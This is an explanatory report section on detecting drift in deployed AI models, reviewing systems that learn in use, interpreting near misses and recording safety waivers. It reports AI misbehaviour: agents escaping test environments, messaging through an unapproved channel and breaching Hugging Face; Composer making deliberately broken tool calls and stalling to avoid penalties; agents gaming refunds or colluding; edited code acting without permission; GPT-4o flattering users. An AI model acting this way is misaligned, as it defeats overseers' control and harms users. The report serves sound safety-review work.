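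The researchers removed the safety training from three open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and saved ten altered versions of each. In 48 trials of 2,000 samples each, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When the researchers compared each model with itself, the test gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. The 24 such trials per model are too few to establish this rate alone, but the mathematics of the bets guarantees the same 5% limit.

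The test also lets an auditor choose how much change to tolerate. Richter and colleagues trained Llama on five groups of unrelated tasks, which made its answers more toxic. The test detected all five models when the tolerance covered only the effect of different sampling settings, but none when it was large enough to permit anything short of drastic changes. The most toxic model was trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a comparison model trained to refuse less. A developer could easily have failed to check it for toxicity.

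### Has the provider changed the model?

Customers who use a model over the internet can't see whether the provider has altered it, and sometimes the provider doesn't know either. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that no review of a new model version would have caught degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

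Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of text from a provider with samples from the original model. With an average of only 10 samples per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

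Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the method on smaller models whose weights a provider had stored less precisely to save money. It detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is little better than chance. Differences in the software that runs a model could also make the same weights look like two different models.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. This method could detect a single step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but many providers do not reveal these probabilities.

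In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so an answer that used to vary becomes constant. They tested this on altered versions of nine open models, using five prompts and three samples of each. A changed model scored higher on their measure of change than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only a model's output scored 61%.

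They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Nobody has confirmed the other seven in the same way, though two may reflect a similar swap.

These methods detect that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful, so they would flag a safety improvement as readily as a fault. They work best as a low-effort first alarm, after which the developer or customer runs a behavioural test like Richter's.

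### How small a change can a test detect?

Kaplan argues that anyone who reports drift should first measure how much the results vary without it. He asked each model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access than its task needed, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, as expected at the 5% level. Most of the variation came from the models being tested and little from the judge, so adding questions improves the test more than a better judge would.

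Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time. This was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, with 30 questions each in six wordings, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, with 35 questions. When he trained one model on correct medical advice, its refusal rate fell from 87% to 79%, but the test was too small to show whether this was chance. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. A small test can therefore show "no significant change" despite a serious decline, so the developer should state how large a decline the test could have missed.

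Most of these studies compare two fixed versions of a model, which is easier than finding gradual drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested charts on gradual drift within long conversations. The researchers developed their alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma within 33 turns. A simpler threshold on another measure detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also flagged 6 of the 12 conversations without drift with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

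The researchers also found that in ordinary conversations, quality started to fall at the first turn, before the period they used to define normal behaviour, so the baseline already included the decline. Drift over months of updates is a different problem, but these results suggest that alarm limits may not transfer from one model to another, and that a model may already be getting worse when the chart begins.

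### Choosing what to measure

A single overall score can hide drift. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan trained a model on harmful advice and tested seven aspects of its behaviour. The average across all seven did not change, although self-interest and acceptance of oversight clearly did. Developers should therefore keep a separate chart for each behaviour that could cause serious harm.

Separate charts produce more false alarms. If a developer runs 50 independent charts with k = 0.5 and h = 5, one of them will raise a false alarm about every 19 weeks. Raising h to about 8.9 would restore the original rate of one false alarm in 930 weeks across all 50 charts, but the expected alarm in the weekly example would then come in week 11 instead of week 9. That is a modest delay for watching 50 behaviours, and separate charts are still much better than averaging them.

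Increases in rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one answer out of 10,000, and an update doubles that rate. With 1,000 prompts a week, the developer would expect about five cases a year before the update and ten after it. Even with a full year of results after the update, a test at the 5% level would detect the doubling only about 60% of the time. Adding ordinary prompts would improve detection slowly. Writing prompts that are likely to provoke the harm usually works better, as does tracking a milder and more common behaviour that tends to precede it, such as partly complying with a dangerous request. Kaplan also had a judge rate answers from 1 to 7, because a pass or fail grade can miss answers that are getting worse but still acceptable.

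If the prompts come from real users, the score can change even when the model hasn't. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 5% of medical questions and 1% of all others. If a quarter of the questions are medical, the overall rate is 2%. If their share grows to half, the rate rises to 3%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible sources of drift, including the documents a system retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy.

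The developer can separate these causes by charting each type of request separately and by running a stored reference version on the same new prompts. If both versions get worse, the requests or the grader have probably changed. If only the current version gets worse, the cause is in the model or the system around it. A shift in users still matters because more people are getting bad answers, but retraining the model may not be the right response.

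Reusing the same prompts every week removes the variation that comes from drawing new ones. If a model always fails on the same 20 prompts out of 1,000, a failure on a twenty-first is easy to notice. But the result applies only to those prompts, and they become less useful over time, like other fixed test items. A reasonable compromise is to reuse some prompts to detect small changes and draw the rest fresh each week, with a separate chart for each group.

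Developers must also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Answers to different wordings of one question are not independent, so Kaplan treats each group of wordings as a single unit. He cites research that found standard errors from typical evaluations were 40–60% too small. If a developer's standard error is half what it should be, a CUSUM set for one false alarm in 930 weeks will produce one about every 27 weeks. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

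### Behaviour that nobody measures

A chart can detect changes only in what the developer measures. Charting toxic language will not reveal that a model has begun to flatter users, and testing single questions will not show how it behaves after eight hours of unattended work. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. They add that nobody yet has a reliable score for some dangerous behaviours, such as deception.

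Measurements inside the model can fill part of the gap. When Kaplan's model used reasoning, its answers showed little of the drift, but measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training data grew. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to take these measurements, which cover only traits that researchers have already chosen to look for.

Developers also need people to read samples of ordinary conversations and agents' work without a checklist, and to investigate complaints that match no existing category. When this turns up a new problem, the developer has no past measurements of it. If the developer has kept old versions working, it can measure the problem in them and find out whether it appeared last week or has been growing for a year.

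## Reviewing systems that keep learning between releases

Version-by-version review depends on the system staying the same from the day reviewers test it until the next release. Some AI systems change in the meantime because they learn from use.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Without the freeze, the test results would not apply to the model people use. The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, saying they are security professionals, and often they are. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it may refuse a little less each month without anyone attacking it. Constant testing would not fully solve this,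 because the assistant could also learn from the tests.

A system can learn through changes to its memory, to its instructions, tools and workflow, or to its weights. The Initiative is concerned with weights. It overstates the difference between weights and memory when it argues that a developer can delete a harmful document from memory, but that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Deleted memories often survive elsewhere in the system, and a developer who has saved a copy of the weights can easily restore them as a whole. In experiments, agents with fixed weights have also changed their behaviour a great deal.

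In January 2026 the Initiative thought that continual learning at scale had not yet reached leading models, but one company already updates its model's weights from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, retrain their model Composer on users' reactions and release new weights as often as every five hours. Before each release, they run the new weights through their evaluation suites to check for significant regressions.

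Reviewers still have versions to test here, but there could be about 1,750 a year. If each version scored a hundredth of a percentage point lower on some measure than the one before, no test would detect the individual drops, but they would add up to 17.5 points after a year. Jackson and colleagues do not mention comparing new versions with an older, fixed one.

Composer reportedly picked up two faults in use. It began deliberately making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. It also began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The company noticed the second fault through monitoring and changed the reward.

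### Experiments on learning in use

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its weights stayed the same, but with these notes in its prompt it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

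In another experiment, a system revised its own workflow to score better on coding problems. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them, favouring detailed answers. When the request was harmful, the most detailed answer could also be the most dangerous. A reviewer who only read the new workflow would probably have thought it harmless and approved it.

These two experiments measured only the start and the end. Shao and colleagues also tested two models every 10 steps for 200 steps as the models trained themselves on coding tasks they had created, and safety declined gradually. A simulated customer service agent, by contrast, changed suddenly. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The researchers used only ten test queries, so chance may have exaggerated the change, but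 the agent's logs support their explanation.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how rewarded experience can override training. They trained small models to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave them easy problems the models could solve without it. The models became less likely to use the tool on hard problems, where they often needed it, and their accuracy fell. Although the paper's title suggests a sudden change, the decline was mostly gradual, and it was closer to a loss of competence than a loss of safety.

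In the second experiment, eight agents could profit by colluding if enough of them took part. When four were enough, one kind of training initially cut collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again over three rounds as the agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and the rate fell, often to almost zero. Experience can therefore reinforce good behaviour or erode it, depending on what gets rewarded.

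Memory can cause harm even when an agent is not trying to improve. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI office assistants thousands of routine messages and forms. After every 200 interactions, they saved the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 test requests, without letting it store them. They then repeated each request with no memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant behaved safely without memory but unsafely with it, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. An example would be passing one patient's details to another.

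Violations usually rose as the memory grew, especially in designs that searched old material widely. The main test requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so ordinary users would see lower rates, but a random set of requests showed the same trend. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested developer agents running on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as unrelated notes accumulated, though the test had only 20 tasks.

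| What changed in use | Measure | Start | Later | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on coding strategies | Refusal of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | Unknown |
| Workflow | Refusal of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | Unknown |
| Experience of easy mathematics problems | Tool use on hard problems, most affected model | 57.3% | 17.2% | Gradual |
| Memory of office work | Violations caused by memory, most affected designs | 0%, by definition | About 30–50% | Gradual |

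Comparing each later state with the starting state would have revealed all of these changes, but the researchers found them that way, so their experiments cannot show how much such a comparison misses. Comparing each state only with the one before would have worked less well. In the mathematics experiment, a reviewer who tolerated a loss of 10 points per round would have objected to the first round and approved the next four, in which tool use fell by another 24 points in total.

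Safety can also get worse while usefulness improves. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of test tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged agents, but also had more safety failures. A review based only on task completion would have recorded an improvement.

There is some evidence that models' stated values remain stable when they modify themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the values in the prompts, even after GPT-4o made about 100 revisions. However, Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour, so an agent could keep a sentence about honesty in its instructions and still start refusing fewer harmful requests.

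### Taking and testing snapshots

When a system has no fixed version, reviewers can create one by taking a snapshot, a saved copy of everything that can alter its behaviour, including its weights, prompts, memory, tools, workflow and permissions. They should schedule snapshots by use as well as time, since a busy agent may learn more in a day than another does in a month, and take one before and after any major reorganization of memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) cites an agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse after its memory was condensed.

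Between snapshots, the system should log what it learned, which interaction each change came from, and which later notes or tools it built on that change. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that records every change in a permanent log and can rebuild earlier states from it. After a sudden failure, reviewers can use such a log to look for the interaction that preceded it, such as a refund.

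Reviewers then test a copy of the snapshot that cannot store anything, so the system does not learn from the test. They give the same requests to the system in its original state. As with other drift checks, this comparison also shows whether users' requests have changed. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran assistants on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations increased with and without memory because the emails had become more sensitive.

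The next step is to cap how much can change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that a new state must improve on the current one in at least one chosen respect and stay within a set margin of a fixed reference on every protected measure. Replacing the reference requires a separate test with its own allowance for loss. If the margin is 2 points and reviewers replace the reference four times, allowing a loss of 1 point each time, the system can end up at most 6 points below the original reference. This limit holds only if the measure and the kinds of requests stay the same and every test result is correct.

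A developer can also limit the number of new memories or changed instructions between reviews. Once the system reaches the limit, it can keep working but stop learning until someone has tested it. Such a limit would not have prevented the refund failure, which followed a single incident, so a few critical behaviours need much more frequent checks.

Lonkar's procedure requires a lot of testing. In simulations, a simpler rule accepted harmful changes in 2,997 of 3,000 runs when the judge overrated new states. Checking the judge against a trusted standard for every proposed change prevented all of these errors. But with 5,000 samples for each of the two checks on every measure, the procedure accepted only 53–76% of the useful changes. It needed 20,000 samples per check to accept them all. Few developers could test an agent on that scale several times a day, and Lonkar has not tried the procedure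 on a real agent.

Personal memory also makes review difficult, because a million people using an assistant that remembers them soon have a million different systems. The developer cannot test them all or freely read what they store. It can build artificial histories of different lengths and test the assistant with each before release, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. This would reveal the typical effects of a long memory, but not the effect of one user's unusual history.

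### What a rollback does not restore

Withdrawing an ordinary update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, removes only that update. Restoring an earlier snapshot of a system that has kept learning also erases everything useful it has learned since, such as a user's corrections and preferences.

Reversing only the harmful change avoids this loss but is harder. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write 600 changes to an agent's settings, tools and supporting software. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41%) failed a test of whether the system could reverse them under varied conditions. For example, the system can restore an old time limit only if it recorded that limit before changing it. Most of the failures were avoidable, because a program with a larger set of undo commands and full information could reverse 191 of the 197 changes.

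A deleted memory may also survive in whatever the agent derived from it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record had no effect because its content remained in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and temporary storage. Regenerating only what depended on the record removed the content completely, with about a ninth of the text generation that a full reset required. *MemCut* (2026) tested agents' memories with 456 invented secrets. After a model had chosen ten more messages to delete, 39–76% of the secrets could still be worked out from what remained.

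Other effects lie outside the agent, such as sent emails, payments and bad instructions that other agents have copied. The cause may also remain after a rollback. If Cursor's makers had restored Composer's old weights without correcting the reward, the model would probably have learned the same tricks again.

Even a perfectly restored state may be unsafe if conditions have changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, 2026) started with programs that checked permission before every protected action. AI models then edited the programs to make them more efficient, for instance by storing the result of a check and reusing it until the local permission record changed. The edited programs passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone withdraw permission elsewhere without changing the local record. In 22 of 24 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the edited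 program acted without permission, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

A comparison using only the old tests would have shown nothing wrong. In 48 further runs, a system that chose programs by their old test scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of the runs, although a correct one was available every time. Repeating the tests under the new rule fixed this on the main test suite, but separate tests still found unsafe programs in three runs. Developers should therefore retest a saved state before returning to it.

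Zhang and colleagues also found that rejecting a bad update does not make a system safe if the version already running has failed. In 14 cases, the running program and both proposed repairs failed their tests. Keeping the running program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made them all safe. If no saved state passes, the system should stop until one does.

### How far developers use these practices

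Cursor's makers test frequent updates in a commercial product, but much of the evidence for the fuller procedure comes from research prototypes and simulations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed limits on drift, logs of what a model learns and continuous certification, but acknowledged that none was fully developed. In its survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls rollback "the rarest capability". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found little evidence on repairing what an agent had derived from a bad memory, or on whether the problem returned once learning resumed.

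In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined 50 agent systems and found 128 public reports of people using their recovery features. Only 19 described a full recovery, and rollback fully succeeded in just one of 15 reports. People are more likely to write about a failure than a routine success, so the true success rate is probably higher. But none of the 26 coding tools in the study offered a way to compensate for effects outside the agent.

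## Reading near misses and uneventful releases

After a run of releases without a serious incident, a developer may conclude that its reviews are working. The record supports that conclusion more strongly if it is long and the next release closely resembles the earlier ones.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

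p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Once n reaches a few dozen, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. A vehicle with a 1-in-25 chance of failing on each flight would complete its first 24 flights safely 38% of the time, so NASA's clean record was weak evidence that the shuttle was any safer than that.

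The formula also assumes that the failure rate never changes. If it does, the limit applies only to the average rate over the past trials. Suppose an AI developer's first release has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident, and the chance doubles with each release because the models become more capable. The developer has an 88% chance of getting through the first seven releases without a serious incident. The eighth release has a 12.8% chance of causing one.

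New uses weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a model has handled a million conversations without a serious failure, and 1,000 of them were about doses of medicine. The limit on the failure rate is three in a million for conversations in general but three in a thousand for questions about doses. If the developer now sells the model to hospitals, only the second figure is relevant.

The formula also works only if the developer learns of every serious failure. If the developer learns of only one in every 100, the true limit is 100 times higher than the formula gives. And a million conversations count as a million trials only if they can fail independently. A flaw that appears only when a particular tool breaks down could affect every user at once, and a month without a breakdown doesn't test for it.

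Large amounts of usage data are good evidence about common, visible failures of a system that has not changed. For example, a day of heavy traffic after an update can show that the update did not double the rate of crashes. It is much weaker evidence about harm that is rare, delayed or hard to see, such as bad advice that a user follows months later.

### Experiments on near misses

Many clean records also contain events that nearly went wrong, and people tend to read these as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful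 one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

In later experiments in the same Dillon and Tinsley paper, participants chose between a risky and a safer course of action themselves. Both groups saw the same failure data, but one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

The near-miss group felt safer, but its members had not lowered their estimates of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore rejected the rational explanation for the result, which is that surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than people thought.

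The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

Later work mostly supports these findings. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. In 2023 Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated a well-known 1988 experiment on the more general tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, and found a stronger effect than the original had.

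However, not every close call makes people careless. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect on evacuation and did not find one. Most of the direct evidence on near misses comes from the same few researchers, and the experiments used hypothetical decisions. This evidence is still better than the penny-jar study of gradual change, which failed to replicate.

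### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

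OpenAI explained the mistake twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the mistake to training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, also describes the review before launch.

The update combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

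When OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, scores on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. The release tests did not measure sycophancy either, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

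OpenAI's reviewers weighed the evidence much as NASA's did. The testers had an impression they could not quantify, as Thiokol's engineers did on the night before Challenger's launch, and the reviewers gave more weight to favourable data. OpenAI also counted users' approval in the model's favour, which is a poor test for flattery because people often enjoy it. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block a launch, so reviewers could have got used to bad results on them without anyone deciding to accept those results.

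But a missing test and a bad decision about conflicting evidence adequately explain the launch. It was not itself a case of normalization, because OpenAI's reviewers had not recognized the sycophancy. Once they did, the company withdrew the update instead of accepting its behaviour as normal.

A slower decline may have come before the update that OpenAI rolled back. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without adding a test for it to the release process. Each update could have made the model slightly more flattering without anyone noticing. The rollback restored a version that had not been through such a test either. OpenAI could settle the question by running a current sycophancy test on the stored versions.

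The company caught the April change quickly because it was abrupt and 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. That is reassuring about sudden, visible faults, but if the same change had arrived in ten small steps, users' complaints would not have been concentrated in a single weekend.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to give testers' impressions more weight and to explain the known limitations of small updates.

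OpenAI has made some of these changes. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, includes a sycophancy test on which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard tests for new models. These additions fill the gap in measurement, but they do not show whether testers' doubts can now stop a launch when test results are good, which was the harder promise to keep. OpenAI could show that they can by disclosing any launches it delayed because of such doubts.

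### How OpenAI classified the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more than a near miss, because OpenAI's agents obtained some private data, but near misses preceded it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident. Staff blocked the route they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the evaluations, but within days the agents had found another way out.

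The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant, so OpenAI treated the episode as a technical fault. Repairing a fault is a good reason to restart, but a much weaker one if the model tends to look for ways around its limits, because it will probably look for another way.

OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, also called the break-in a "security incident" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had come to see the break-in as misalignment, in which models resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. By late August, OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot".

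OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 already had a section on identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. But new kinds of behaviour may not fit existing categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents had filled a German wiki. The EU Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident was not clearly either.

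There was also a dispute about whether the July models had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. An expert told Fortune (2026) that they had, on a plain reading of the company's policy. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. The threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", so people can disagree about how many flaws it must find and how serious they must be.

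Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the incident and early evidence that Astra, a model that was not involved, might meet the Critical threshold. But Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the incident alone would have led to the training pause.

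### What changed in approvals

The clearest change is that when OpenAI's monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, the responsible teams are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In early July, work resumed even though nobody leading the response had understood the earlier signals.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also sets out a plan for grading misaligned behaviour by severity, with a response for each level. Staff would have to report an agent that tried to get around a boundary or coordinated with others without permission, even if the behaviour did not look like an ordinary security problem. OpenAI also plans to clarify who can stop an activity and who can approve restarting it.

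OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI did not say in its posts of August 18 and 26 how much evidence would be enough, so readers could not check whether the results had met a standard set in advance. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such frontier run. Such documentation would make the next restart easier to check, provided the developer writes the criteria before seeing the results.

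OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates how much warning it would give in a future incident, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. People had already seen the first signs more than six weeks before the breach, so earlier detection alone would not have been enough.

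Some employees may have warned the company even earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees told top executives the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw some of the messages, but the report depends partly on the employees' own account. If the report is right, production pressure helped keep the warning from changing anything.

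The events before July fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy better than normalization. One team saw the agents' behaviour, but the people who decided to restart the evaluations did not learn what it meant. There is no sign that OpenAI officially reviewed the behaviour and declared it acceptable, as NASA did with eroded O-rings.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as a warning

There is usually a plausible reason to carry on after an event that did little damage. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down, before a release or a training run, which events will count as warnings and what each will require. They should define these events by what the system does, not by which department would normally handle them, because the May signals got lost between departments.

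| Event | Easy reason to dismiss it | A rule to write beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and harms nobody | Staff have closed the gap | Do not restart until reviewers can explain why the agent left |
| Testers find a new model's manner odd | Users like it | Do not launch until someone has measured what the testers describe |
| A second safeguard stops a harmful action | The safeguards worked | Record a failure of the first safeguard |

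Reviewers should judge a warning by what could have happened. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. It helps to ask what prevented the greater harm. If a safeguard stopped the agents as its designers intended, the event is some evidence that the safeguard works, but if the agents happened to choose a target where they could do little damage, the outcome is not evidence in the system's favour.

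Reviewers can turn this judgement into a rough number. Suppose a developer has made 24 releases with six near misses and no accident. If each near miss had a one-in-ten chance of ending in serious harm, the risk was about 2.5% per release. All six would still end without serious harm 53% of the time, so the lack of an accident is not surprising. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but colleagues can argue with a written guess more easily than with an unstated belief that the risk is zero.

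A single near miss is often easy to explain, so reviewers also need to look at the series. Suppose a system is used equally in every quarter of a year, and the quarters have 1, 2, 4 and 7 near misses, in that order. Staff might find a different cause for each one and close all 14 cases. But if the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be only about a 3% chance of at least 11 of the 14 falling in the second half of the year.

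The series should also include severity, because serious cases can increase while the overall rate stays steady. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, had risen sharply.

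Reviewers can keep false alarms manageable by reserving an automatic pause for events that could have caused severe harm and logging the rest for the next review. They should also expect the number of recorded near misses to rise when a developer improves its monitoring, as OpenAI did in August. They can run the new monitor on old logs and compare the two periods again to find out whether the system has become more dangerous or the staff are detecting more.

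## Recording exceptions and changes to safety policies

A developer can lower its safety standard without any test result changing. Suppose its policy forbids releasing a model that complies with more than 2% of harmful requests, and a new model complies with 2.6%. Managers could still release it by signing a waiver, deciding that the policy was written for chatbots and doesn't cover this coding agent, or raising the limit to 3%. The score is 2.6% in every case, so a chart of test results would not show that the standard had been lowered.

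In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger with coding agents than with chatbots. Whoever is right, the exception appeared only after the model was scored, and a limit has little effect if a company can avoid it by describing the product differently.

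NASA also changed a standard by relabelling the shuttle. In 1982 it declared the shuttle "operational", although the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls it a developmental vehicle. The label mattered because engineers expect surprises from a test vehicle and allow time to study them. NASA stopped using the word in that sense after Challenger, but the Board found that it kept planning as if it could launch a shuttle on or near any date it chose.

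### What a waiver should contain

A waiver is the most honest of these methods because the rule stays in force and somebody signs for the exception, but waivers become a problem when they accumulate. *Florida Today* reported in the summer of 2003 that the shuttle had launched with twice as many waivers for flaws that could destroy it as when Challenger was lost. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, which recalls that report, gives a figure of 1,672 but leaves unclear which date it refers to, so the later total was either 1,672 or about 3,300. The Columbia board was also concerned about the number of waivers.

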